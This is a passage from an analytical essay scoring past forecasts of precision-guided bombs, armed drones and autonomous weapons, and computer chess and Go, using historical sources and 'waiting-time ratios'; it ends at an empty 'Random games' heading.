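The Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam became the standard demonstration of precision weapons. In the first attacks, in April 1965, 79 aircraft dropped 638 bombs and fired about 300 rockets and missiles, but the bridge stayed up. It survived about 870 sorties over seven years, in which the attackers lost 11 aircraft according to Air & Space Forces Magazine and 29 according to Gillespie. On 13 May 1972, 12 aircraft with 24 laser-guided bombs made it unusable. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *27 Apr 1972* credits an earlier strike, which also used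 laser-guided bombs.

The bombs of May 1972 were also heavier, at 2,000 or 3,000 pounds each, compared with 750 pounds in April 1965. Officials also overstated the new bombs' accuracy. In a June 1972 newspaper report, reposted by The Battle of Kontum (1972), they put the error of a laser-guided bomb at five feet or less. But according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Getting Closer*, almost half of the laser-guided bombs dropped during the war hit their targets, and most of the rest landed within 25 feet.

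### Doubts about whether they would work in war

Vietnam had shown that precision bombing was possible, so the argument moved to whether it would work in a war against the Soviet Union. William Perry, who ran weapons development at the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981, wanted precision weapons, stealth aircraft and better reconnaissance to make up for the Soviet bloc's three-to-one advantage in tanks and artillery. In a speech printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine as *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997), he recalled critics saying that the confusion of battle would make the technology ineffective and that soldiers would find it too complex to operate and maintain.

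The best-known critics were the military reformers, about a dozen retired officers and Pentagon analysts led by John Boyd, Pierre Sprey and Franklin Spinney. According to a history in Air Force Magazine (2008) that is openly hostile to them, the reformers argued that complex weapons were too expensive to buy in large numbers, broke down often, and did worse in combat than simple ones. They mostly criticized aircraft, tanks and air-to-air missiles, but in 1983 their ally Senator Gary Hart also tried to cancel a night targeting system and a new version of the Maverick, a guided missile for attacking tanks.

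Hart and his aide William Lind wrote in 1986 that the radar-guided Sparrow missile had hit only 8 to 10% of the time in Vietnam, and even Air Force Magazine accepts that it wasn't very accurate there. But the reformers were too quick to assume that the next version would be much the same. An improved Sparrow scored 23 of the Air Force's 40 air-to-air victories in the 1991 Gulf War, although it still hit less than 40% of the time.

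### Missile accuracy

Experts on nuclear missiles worried that the weapons would become too accurate. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of a warhead's power, so halving a missile's CEP (the radius within which half its warheads are expected to land) does as much against a buried silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Bunn and Tsipis, two analysts of nuclear strategy, wrote that by the autumn of 1977 the Soviet Union was testing a guidance system so accurate that, by simple calculations, most American land-based missiles were at risk from a surprise attack.

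Those calculations depended on the missiles' CEP, which no one could check. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *Inventing Accuracy* that engineers construct this figure from test flights, instruments, models and assumptions rather than simply observing it, and that other people then have to decide whether to trust it. Air forces could check their claims about bombs against the craters, but nobody has fired these missiles at an enemy's silos.

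### The Gulf War and after

The 1991 war against Iraq seemed to settle the argument about precision weapons. Some of their successes surprised even the forces using them. Under American tactics manuals, laser-guided bombs were for single fixed targets deep in enemy territory, and other weapons were for tanks. When the other weapons destroyed too few Iraqi tanks, F-111 bombers began attacking the tanks at night with 500-pound laser-guided bombs. Gillespie credits the F-111s with destroying 1,500 tanks, other vehicles and guns.

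Official claims again exceeded the evidence. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review by congressional auditors, found that many claims for the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. The Pentagon had said the F-117's bombs hit 80% of the time. The auditors could not corroborate a third of those hits, The Spokesman-Review reported, and Aviation Week's *On Second Thought* puts the auditors' own estimate at 41 to 60%. They also found that a target such as a bridge took four to ten laser-guided bombs, although advocates had talked of one bomb per target.

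Perry replied that the auditors had missed the point by counting bombs dropped instead of targets destroyed. He was right about the measure, but the figure of four to ten bombs is already per target destroyed. That is several times more than advertised, though still far fewer than the hundreds of unguided bombs the same job could take. The reformers' broad prediction was therefore wrong, but they were largely right to doubt official accuracy figures.

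Guided bombs made up only 7% of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, and few aircraft could carry them. The share rose to roughly a third in Kosovo in 1999, more than half in Afghanistan in 2001 and about two thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Satellite guidance helped because it worked through cloud and dust, which had often blocked lasers. Guided bombs became the usual kind almost sixty years after the sinking of the *Roma*.

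## What was forecast for drones and autonomous weapons?

Forecasts about drones often merge four capabilities that arrived decades apart: flying by radio control from the ground, carrying weapons, fighting other aircraft, and choosing targets without human approval. Radio-controlled aircraft flew before the Second World War, and armed drones have been used regularly in combat since 2001. Drones have only recently begun to bring down other aircraft in any number, and governments still disagree about whether any weapon chooses its own targets.

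### Remotely flown and armed aircraft

Just after the victory over Japan in 1945, General Henry Arnold, who also wanted to prepare for intercontinental missiles, said that aircraft "with no men in them at all" might fight the next war. Whiteman Air Force Base's *Evolution of airpower* quotes a version in which he then told his listeners to throw out everything they had learned about aviation in war. America's next war began in Korea five years later, and people flew nearly all the aircraft in it. That doesn't refute Arnold, since he had spoken only of a possibility, but his remark was a poor guide to what an air force would need in 1950.

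He had some basis for it. British gunners had practised on radio-controlled biplanes in the 1930s, and in 1944 the US Navy flew a few explosive-laden drones into Japanese positions, steering them by television. In Vietnam the Americans used Firebees, jet-powered target drones converted for reconnaissance. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), some flew within range of enemy missiles to record the guidance signals and transmit them home before a missile destroyed the drone.

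A Firebee drone fired a guided missile at a test target in December 1971, but an American Predator did not carry out a missile strike in Afghanistan until October 2001. The British document attributes the change to satellite positioning, better sensors, communication links and computer processors, which engineers could by then combine in one aircraft. A 1970 forecast about "armed drones" could therefore have been right about the first demonstration but wrong by a generation about when they would enter service.

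### A third of the force by 2010

In 2000 the US Congress expected, or at least demanded, much faster progress. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Experts* reported a proposal by Senator John Warner of Virginia, a former Secretary of the Navy. He wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Congress wrote both figures into law that October as goals for the armed forces. One expert in the article thought engineers could already be designing "our last manned combat aircraft".

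The armed forces missed both goals. In 2010 they had no unmanned deep-strike aircraft in service. They had armed Predators and Reapers, but these were slow, propeller-driven aircraft that needed skies free of serious air defences. Over Yugoslavia in 1999, NATO had lost 15 unmanned aircraft and only two crewed ones. Boeing had been developing a jet that might have filled the deep-strike role, under a $131 million programme meant to last 42 months. Its X-45A dropped a guided bomb in a test in 2004, but the Pentagon ended the follow-on programme two years later. The ground robots sent to Iraq and Afghanistan mostly dealt with bombs and were not combat vehicles.

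Both goals were still unmet in late 2026, so the waiting-time ratios are below 0.4 for the aircraft and below 0.6 for the vehicles. These ratios may not reflect what legislators expected, because a legislature can set a target to push reluctant officials without believing that they will reach it. The remark about the last crewed combat aircraft is better evidence of what people expected, and the view persisted. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence noted that people increasingly described the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35, as the last crewed fighter. But in 2025 the United States chose Boeing to build a new crewed fighter, the F-47.

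Congress had asked for a third of the bombers to be unmanned. The goal would have looked prescient if it had covered all American military aircraft, since nearly one in three was unmanned by early 2012. Most of these were Ravens, reconnaissance drones that weigh about two kilograms and that a soldier launches by hand.

### Cheap drones and the war in Ukraine

In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence worried that unmanned aircraft would become as expensive as crewed ones. It cited prices of $38 million to $103 million for a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, and thought an unmanned combat jet might cost as much as the newest fighters. If costs stayed low, swarms of small armed drones could "quickly overwhelm and disable even the most advanced air defence systems". But nobody had yet developed suitable small weapons, and the ministry thought that doing so might cost too much. It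 expected even smaller drones, under 25 grams, to serve as disposable weapons against people, though short battery life, wind and rain would cause problems.

This forecast was right about the threat but missed how cheaply people could build such weapons. By 2016 Islamic State fighters in Iraq were dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters. In Ukraine, soldiers fitted hobby drones with explosives and 3D-printed parts, and many of these weapons cost less than $1,000. A pilot in a bunker or a line of trees, often miles away, watches the drone's video and steers the drone into a vehicle or a soldier.

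Ukrainian officials said they had made more than a million of these first-person-view drones in 2024. Russia claimed that it could make 4,000 a day, and each country aimed to make three to four million in 2025. In early 2025 Roman Kostenko, who chaired the defence and intelligence committee of Ukraine's parliament, estimated that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides, and some commanders estimated up to 80% in particular battles. These estimates come from people fighting the war, and nobody has an independent count. Ukraine's military also reported that Russian drone attacks rose from about 2,600 in 2022 to 13,800 in 2024. These figures show the trend but clearly leave out most small drones, since Russia claimed it could make 13,800 of them in under four days.

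Armed drones had therefore come into wide use within about a decade of the British document, though hardly in the form that took up most of its pages. It also predicted that disruptive military technology would come from the commercial sector, which is roughly what happened. The Royal Air Force later wrote in its *RAF Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* that the professional use of drones had developed "at a rate unimaginable 5 years ago". *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020, and these included swarms of armed drones, so some people had imagined at least part of this development.

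Most of the drones in Ukraine would not have counted as unmanned aircraft under the British definition, which covered aircraft that are "normally recoverable" and excluded anything designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to come back. Scoring a 2011 forecast about "unmanned aircraft" strictly by that definition would leave out the weapon that has changed the war most. The document's own preface, however, gives the Fritz-X, the German guided bomb of 1943, as an early unmanned aircraft.

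### Drones against other aircraft

The UK Ministry of Defence was less hopeful about air-to-air combat. It accepted that an unmanned aircraft could carry air-to-air missiles, but British researchers had done little work on this, and matching a crewed fighter would be expensive. The ministry therefore expected crewed aircraft to dominate the task "for at least the next 3 epochs". Each epoch lasted five years and the current one had begun in 2011, so the forecast ran to the end of 2025, or to 2030 if the count starts with the following epoch.

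In December 2002 a Predator drone over Iraq fired a small missile at an Iraqi MiG fighter, missed, and was shot down. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a contest of simulated dogfights between AI programs. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five rounds to none. The simulator helped the program by supplying its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to work out from imperfect sensors. The program also often fired head-on at close range, which safety rules forbid in training because the aircraft may collide.

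AI programs next flew a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. They first controlled it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board, but DARPA said they never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. The agency did not announce who won. In November 2025 the Turkish company Baykar said that its unmanned jet, the Kızılelma, had shot down a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile.

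So the first convincing demonstration came nine years after the forecast if a simulator counts and twelve if it doesn't. Neither date contradicts the forecast, which was about who would do most of the air-to-air fighting. At the end of 2025, air forces still relied on crewed fighters to shoot down other fighters. The planners did not discuss combat between cheap drones. By 2025, Ukraine was using small interceptor drones, some of which rammed their targets, against Russian reconnaissance and attack drones. These air-to-air fights with no pilot aboard either aircraft were becoming routine.

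### Weapons that choose their own targets

The same British document contains two statements about autonomous weapons that seem hard to reconcile. The UK Ministry of Defence imagines a drone that searches an area and reports what it finds to a person, who authorizes the attack, and writes that "it would be only a small technical step" from there to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. But the ministry also writes that an autonomous weapon would probably need artificial intelligence, which by most estimates was more than five but less than fifteen years away.

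The difference comes from the law of war. Before an attack, the attacker must verify that the target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and hold back if the expected civilian harm is out of proportion to the military gain. It is easy to make a drone fire at whatever matches a stored pattern, but the planners thought that only something like human intelligence could judge proportion in a crowded street. They added that a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and little else was around.

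None of these forecasts was long; the fifteen years from March 2011 ended in March 2026. The document also included a chart, based on a ten-level American scale of autonomy, that put "fully autonomous swarms" at around 2025. But elsewhere it described the development of artificial intelligence as uncertain and unlikely within about the next decade. By 2025 some Ukrainian units had software that let a few drones coordinate which would strike first, but people still chose the area and the targets, so the drones remained some way below the top of the scale.

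The best-known long forecast comes from *Losing Humanity*, the November 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It warned that some military and robotics experts had predicted that such weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". "Within" sets only a latest date, so earlier development would be consistent with the forecast, but a reader in 2012 could easily have thought the weapons were at least two decades away.

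Governments discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Most delegations described them as future weapons that nobody had yet developed, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014). Canada said the subject of the talks "does not really exist yet", which made them "rather speculative", and Russia said the meeting was about "future and not existing types of weapons". Germany and Italy agreed that no such weapons were in operation. South Africa thought that the technology was immature but that its deployment was "only a matter of time".

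These statements described the present, and the ones quoted here gave no dates, so they have no waiting-time ratio. People who cite the UN talks as a case of governments calling autonomous weapons "decades away" overstate what the delegations said. Raja Chatila, a French robotics researcher, came closest to a forecast when he told the delegates that machines would not understand and act on complex, changing situations "in the near future".

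Some governments that said the weapons did not exist still wanted to act early. Ecuador and the Holy See wanted to ban them in advance, and pointed to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states had agreed before anyone deployed them. Egypt also wanted a ban, and argued that experience showed it was best to act before a weapon arrived. Canada thought existing law was enough for the time being. Three years later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) reported that many states were still affirming that such weapons "do not exist". The campaign argued that advances in technology were making it "increasingly possible" to design them.

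Some people at the time disputed the claim that no autonomous weapons existed yet. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*, which reported on the 2014 meeting, said that "few such weapons exist now". It could have cited Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles while it waits for a target) that several armies had bought in the 1990s. The crew sends a Harpy to an area, where it searches for radar signals and dives on a transmitter without anyone approving that particular target.

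In the most cited later case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces of the Tripoli government had attacked retreating fighters in Libya in March 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. It gave no evidence that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own targets, and the manufacturer said an operator has to approve each attack. The Kargu-2 may well have been able to attack autonomously, but the report doesn't establish that anyone used it that way.

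In Ukraine, jamming has given both sides a reason to add autonomy. A drone often loses its radio signal in the last few hundred metres, because of jamming or because trees or buildings block it. With AI guidance for the final approach, the pilot marks a target on the screen and an onboard computer tracks it until impact, even if the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. If those figures are right, a unit needs one or two drones for a target that used to take five to ten. Through 2025, people still steered most drones by hand, and many units avoided jamming by controlling the drone through a thin optical fibre trailing behind it.

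A person still chooses the target in this arrangement, much as a pilot does with a laser-guided bomb. Letting the software choose takes some more programming, as the British planners had foreseen. In October 2023 the Ukrainian developers of the Saker Scout drone said that it had already attacked on its own, on a small scale. They had reason to advertise their product, and outsiders have no good way to check the claim, because a drone's wreckage doesn't show whether a person or the software picked the target.

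### How the definition decides the score

At the 2014 meeting, the Netherlands said the central issue was a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human supervision or intervention. France used a stricter definition. According to Wareham, it associated autonomy with unpredictable actions and the capacity to adapt to a changing environment, which would require artificial intelligence that can teach itself, and it excluded existing automated systems. The British definition of 2011 was the strictest, requiring a machine to understand "higher level intent and direction" and to match a human's understanding of the situation.

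The table applies these definitions to a single forecast of 25 years, the middle of the range in *Losing Humanity*, made in November 2012.

| What counts as fully autonomous | First weapon that fits | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Selects and attacks targets once activated (Netherlands) | Harpy, 1990s | None: it arrived before the forecast |
| The same, but it must hunt people or vehicles | Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020, if the UN panel was right | 3.4 |
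| Also learns and acts unpredictably (France) | None publicly known by late 2026 | Below 1.8 |
| Understands a situation as well as a human (UK) | None publicly known by late 2026 | Below 1.8 |

Scorers who agree on every fact about the weapons can therefore judge the same forecast to be out of date when written, more than three times too pessimistic, or still open. Human Rights Watch avoided the first result by treating automatic defences, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, as forerunners of the weapons it had in mind. That distinction is reasonable, since such guns fire at missiles and not at people, but the Harpy is hard to classify this way.

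By 2020 Human Rights Watch was using a different test. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), its survey of the positions of 97 countries, defined the weapons by their lack of "meaningful human control". This suits a treaty, which can require people to keep that control whatever the machine is capable of. It is harder to use for scoring a forecast, because the same weapon can meet the definition in one use and not in another. A soldier arguably has meaningful control over a loitering munition sent to a ten-square-kilometre box containing only enemy tanks, but not over the same munition sent to a city. Norway had already told the 2014 meeting that meaningful human control was limited in some existing weapons.

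American delegates objected to saying that weapons make decisions. They argued that people set the criteria and the machine only matches what its sensors detect against them. They also said there are "no clean dividing lines" along the spectrum of autonomy. They were right about the spectrum, so "when will fully autonomous weapons arrive?" is a poor forecasting question. A better question is when an army will first use a drone that searches for vehicles and attacks one that no person has seen.

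The UK Ministry of Defence expected companies to market ever more capable systems as autonomous, but said that these should count only as automated as long as they followed rules and lacked a human level of understanding. Under Britain's definition, a British official could have truthfully told a UN meeting that no autonomous weapons existed, even if the army had just bought one that met the Dutch definition. The ministry later replaced the document with new doctrine, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that Britain's definition differed from those of most other governments.

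## How well did experts foresee computer chess and Go?

Forecasts about chess and Go are easier to score than forecasts about autonomous weapons, because the games have fixed rules and a match usually has a winner. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The first chess forecasts were far too optimistic, but by 1989 the typical specialist's forecast was off by only a few years. Forecasts for Go ranged from ten years to more than a century, and most were too long.

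### Why faster computers played better chess

A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. Programmers call a single move by one side a ply. At a chosen depth, the program stops and scores every position it has reached, mainly by adding up the values of the pieces (a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9). It then works backwards to choose its first move, assuming that each side always picks its best option.

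*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gives 38 as the typical number of legal moves in a chess position, so each extra ply (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by 38. Alpha-beta pruning cuts that factor to about six. The program drops a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than another it has already examined.

In the 1970s programmers noticed that each extra ply added about 200 points to a program's rating. (A player with a 200-point lead scores about 76%.) Since each extra ply takes six times as much computing, doubling a computer's speed should add about 77 points (200 × log 2 ÷ log 6), even if the programmers learn nothing new about chess. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief designer of Deep Blue, gives an example in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007). David Slate and Larry Atkin thought their program played like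 an ordinary tournament player, but when they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament against people rated some 400 points higher.

Forecasters could therefore extend a measured trend to the champion's rating. The trend held up well afterwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose fairly regularly from 1984 to 2018, with the most notable jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of ordinary progress.

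### Simon's ten years and Levy's bet

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, had no such trend to work from. In November 1957 Simon told a conference in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. The text appeared as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The actual wait was 39.5 years, which gives a waiting-time ratio of 0.25.

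According to Hsu and colleagues, programmers did not get a computer to follow the rules of chess until 1958. Simon's team had just discovered a form of pruning, which may explain the optimism. But pruning saves the most work when a program examines the strongest moves first, and *Computer chess* notes that the team had not foreseen how hard it would be to sort moves that way. In Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, one chess expert recalls laughing at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess".

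John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", also predicted that a program would win within ten years, but against a weaker opponent. At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, he lost a game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and told Levy that a program would beat him within that time. Levy had easily beaten a well-known program a few weeks earlier. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled offering to bet £500, more than half his annual salary. Donald Michie, who ran the University of Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, immediately took half of the bet. Seymour Papert, another leading AI researcher, thought five years would be enough and joined about a year later. The stake eventually reached £1,250.

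Levy won the bet in 1978. In December 1989, a machine called Deep Thought beat him in all four games of a match in London (Thompson, 1990). McCarthy's ratio is therefore 0.47, and Papert's is about 0.25.

Levy was right about the decade, but his longer forecasts were wrong. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him as speculating in 1973 that no program would become an International Master, the title he held, before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction. Computers can't hold official titles, but by the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 games against international masters. A program had therefore reached that standard within 17 years of his forecast, which had allowed at least 27. By 1979 Levy had changed his mind and was sure that a computer would one day be champion.

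### What the players expected

Chess players also had doubts, and the historian Edward Winter has collected many of their statements (Winter, *Chess and Computers*). In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh expected a machine to be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament after 25 years, so his ratio of predicted to actual time is 1.4. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, said that a machine could no more outplay people than a mechanical composer could rival human imagination. In 2004 he went over one of his favourite games with a computer, found "one mistake after another", and accepted that the machine could outdo anyone.

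The American authors I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg wrote in 1963 that people would probably keep the chess championship "for centuries to come", unless someone built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so their exception arguably applied. Bobby Fischer rated computers' chances higher. In 1968, a year before the first Moon landing, he wrote that producing a computer champion couldn't be as hard as getting a man on the Moon, though he hoped it wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

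Kasparov made the worst forecast of all. Asked at a press conference in Paris in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought, which Hsu and other graduate students had built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. Kasparov had implied a wait of at least 12 years, so the ratio of his forecast to the actual wait is at least 14. Twelve years is too short to count as a long forecast, but in 1989 he made one with no time limit. He called the idea of a computer champion "Ridiculous!" and said that no machine would ever beat him, because a program could not match human intuition and imagination.

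Kasparov also argued, more practically, that the very best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses. In 1990 he conceded to Hsu's team that a machine examining a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" In February 1996 he lost the first game of a match against Deep Blue, studied how it played, and then won three of the other five games and drew two. Fifteen months later, the same approach worked only in the first game.

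### The 1989 survey and the trend line

As late as 1984, a panel of experts disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada, predicted when this would happen. Levy and Monty Newborn published the answers in a 1991 book, and a newsgroup thread, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps 1993), summarizes them. The mean was 2005, excluding answers of "never", and the median was about 2000. Hsu said 1994, Levy said 2014, and David Cahlander said never.

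Levy had also plotted program ratings from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached the champion's level in 1994. The table compares these forecasts with the dates of the events they described.

| Forecast | Event | Wait forecast (years) | Wait that occurred (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Champion loses | 10 | 39.5 | 0.25 |
| McCarthy, 1968 | Levy loses a match | 10 | 21.3 | 0.47 |
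| Levy's trend line, 1986 | Champion loses | 8 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Kasparov, 1988 | A grandmaster loses | At least 12 | 0.8 | At least 14 |
| Edmonton median, 1989 | Champion loses | 11 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Edmonton mean, 1989 | Champion loses | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Levy's own answer, 1989 | Champion loses | 25 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | Champion loses | 2 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Hyatt, 1993 | Champion loses | 17–27 | 4.2 | 4.0–6.4 |

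Levy's trend line pointed to 1994, which was three years too early. The survey, taken three years after he drew the line, had a median forecast that was three years too late. Extrapolating the trend therefore did about as well as the typical specialist, despite being done three years earlier. Levy's own answer in the survey was 2014, much further off than his trend line.

Robert Hyatt, a co-author of the program Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in the survey but in March 1993 changed his forecast to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years on the problem of isolated passed pawns, which have no enemy pawn in their way and no friendly pawn to protect them. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes ties up the pieces that have to defend it. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program couldn't, and it couldn't search far enough ahead to find out. He thought computers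 would beat masters despite this weakness, but not Kasparov. He was probably right that no program understood such pawns, but Deep Blue still beat Kasparov in 1997.

Another contributor to the thread, Steven Edwards, bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990, and won with about a year to spare. He then bet his winnings that a computer would reach world-champion level by the end of 1995. He was about seventeen months too early, judging by the 1997 match.

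But the 1997 match may not be the right test. The survey asked when a program would "defeat" the world champion. Hyatt took this to mean a match for the title, while Jay Whitley, who had posted the summary, took it to mean that the computer would be demonstrably superior. Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who followed the match in New York, believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but missed his chances. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), they also pointed out that IBM had secured the match by putting up a $1.1 million prize fund, without having to beat the other top players first. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* suggests a stricter date, 2006, when the best program's rating passed the best human rating on the Swedish computer-chess list. By that standard, the survey's mean was only a year early and Levy's trend line was 12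 years early.

Levy reviewed the forecasts himself in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (Levy 1997). He asked who had been right or nearly right, and by what margin. He compared guesses from the previous two decades with two trend lines, one based on the number of positions programs examined per second and the other on the rating points they gained per year. He concluded that Deep Blue belonged in the world's top four, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, a more cautious claim than the headlines made.

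Hsu and colleagues knew Deep Thought better than anyone, but they were too optimistic about its successor. They planned a machine that would examine a billion positions a second. Assuming 200 rating points for each extra ply of search, it would be rated 3400, about 500 above Kasparov's best, and they thought it might beat him as soon as 1992. The schedule was too ambitious for such a small team, and even in 1997 Deep Blue reached only a fifth of the planned speed.

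The rule also seems to have overestimated the gain from speed. Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, which should have added about 620 rating points and put it about 300 above Kasparov. A player with that advantage scores 85%, but Deep Blue scored 58% in 1997 and 33% in 1996, when it was half as fast. Twelve games are a small sample, but they suggest that an extra ply added fewer rating points at the top level of play than at lower levels.

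Forty years after his own forecast, Simon argued that chess knowledge, more than speed, explained Deep Blue's improvement. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata calculated that doubling the computer's speed between its two matches against Kasparov had let it search only a fraction of a ply (one player's move) deeper. Yet every grandmaster who watched saw a marked change in how it played. Simon and Munakata credited its larger library of openings and better judgement of different kinds of position. Later programs support their argument. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a strong modern program, would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC of 1994. If so, computers were fast enough before Deep Blue, but programmers had not yet worked out how to use them to play that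 well.

Just before the 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, even though they had nine years of computers' results against grandmasters to go on. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who provided the commentary, thought Kasparov would win easily. Most computer-chess specialists did not expect Deep Blue to win yet either. In a message in Farber (1997), *Deep Blue*, sent the day before the last game, the computer scientist Joseph Traub recalled that predictions based on the rate of improvement had pointed to the late 1990s.

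### Why the same methods failed at Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory, and they capture opposing stones by surrounding them. A player has about 200 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so there are 1.6 billion possible positions four moves ahead in Go and 1.5 million in chess. According to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would have taken a year and a half to choose one move if it looked 14 moves ahead.

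Worse, nobody knew how to score the positions at the end of the search. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a rough answer. In Go, a stone is worth something only if the opponent can't capture the group it belongs to, and finding that out can take another long search. A single well-placed stone may turn a player's largest territory into a loss. David Fotland, the author of one of the strongest programs, told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless" for Go. He had given his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic concepts, hoping it would play more like a person.

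Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, made the best-known forecast in the same article, two months after Deep Blue's win. He said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. He was right about how weak the programs were. In Go the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, usually nine at most. In August 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave Fotland's program 29 stones and still won, in a game that *Two Representative Computer Go Games* analyses. But a program's weakness in 1997 was little guide to how fast programs would improve, and Hut, unlike the chess forecasters, had no good trend line.

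In June 1997, McCarthy wrote in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy 1997) that human players divide a board into areas, analyse them separately, and then consider how they interact. He thought this was "absolutely necessary" for Go, and no one knew how to make computers do it well.

### How Myers got to the twenty-second century

In 2006 Bob Myers, who ran a website about Go, put numbers on the problem. A Taipei Times article quotes his rough estimate that a program would need at least 100 times as long to judge a Go position as a chess position, and would face four times as many choices at each move. Together, he said, these meant that Go needed 10²⁷ times as much computing as chess. (The newspaper's website lost the superscript and printed "1,027 times", which would have made the problem look easy.)

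Making computers 10²⁷ times faster requires almost 90 doublings in speed. At one doubling every 18 months, that would take about 135 years, until roughly 2141, so Myers said "sometime in the 22nd century".

The result depends heavily on how far ahead the program has to look. If each ply multiplies the work by four, on top of the factor of 100, it takes about 41 plies to reach 10²⁷. Deep Blue searched only 12 plies in all lines, which would make the factor 100 × 4¹², or 1.7 billion, and the wait 46 years. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the effective number of choices to about its square root, so each ply should take twice as much work as in chess, not four times. That lowers the factor to about 410,000 and the wait to 28 years. The same two inputs can therefore give dates of 2141, 2052 or 2034 for the Go champion.

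Hsu did a similar calculation a year later and estimated ten years. He said a stronger kind of pruning, which Deep Blue had not used, would make the Go tree no bigger than the tree Deep Blue had searched. A program could also store the result of a fight in one corner and reuse it until something nearby changed. For the remaining work, he wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from newer chips, another 100 from using 480 of them together, and the last 100 from ten more years of progress in chip-making.

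Myers limited his estimate to a "chess-like approach", and no one has built a champion Go program that way, so events have not proved him wrong. Readers who wanted to know when a computer would win at Go could easily have missed that condition. Hsu got the date right but expected the win to come from a method that nobody ended up using.

### Random games

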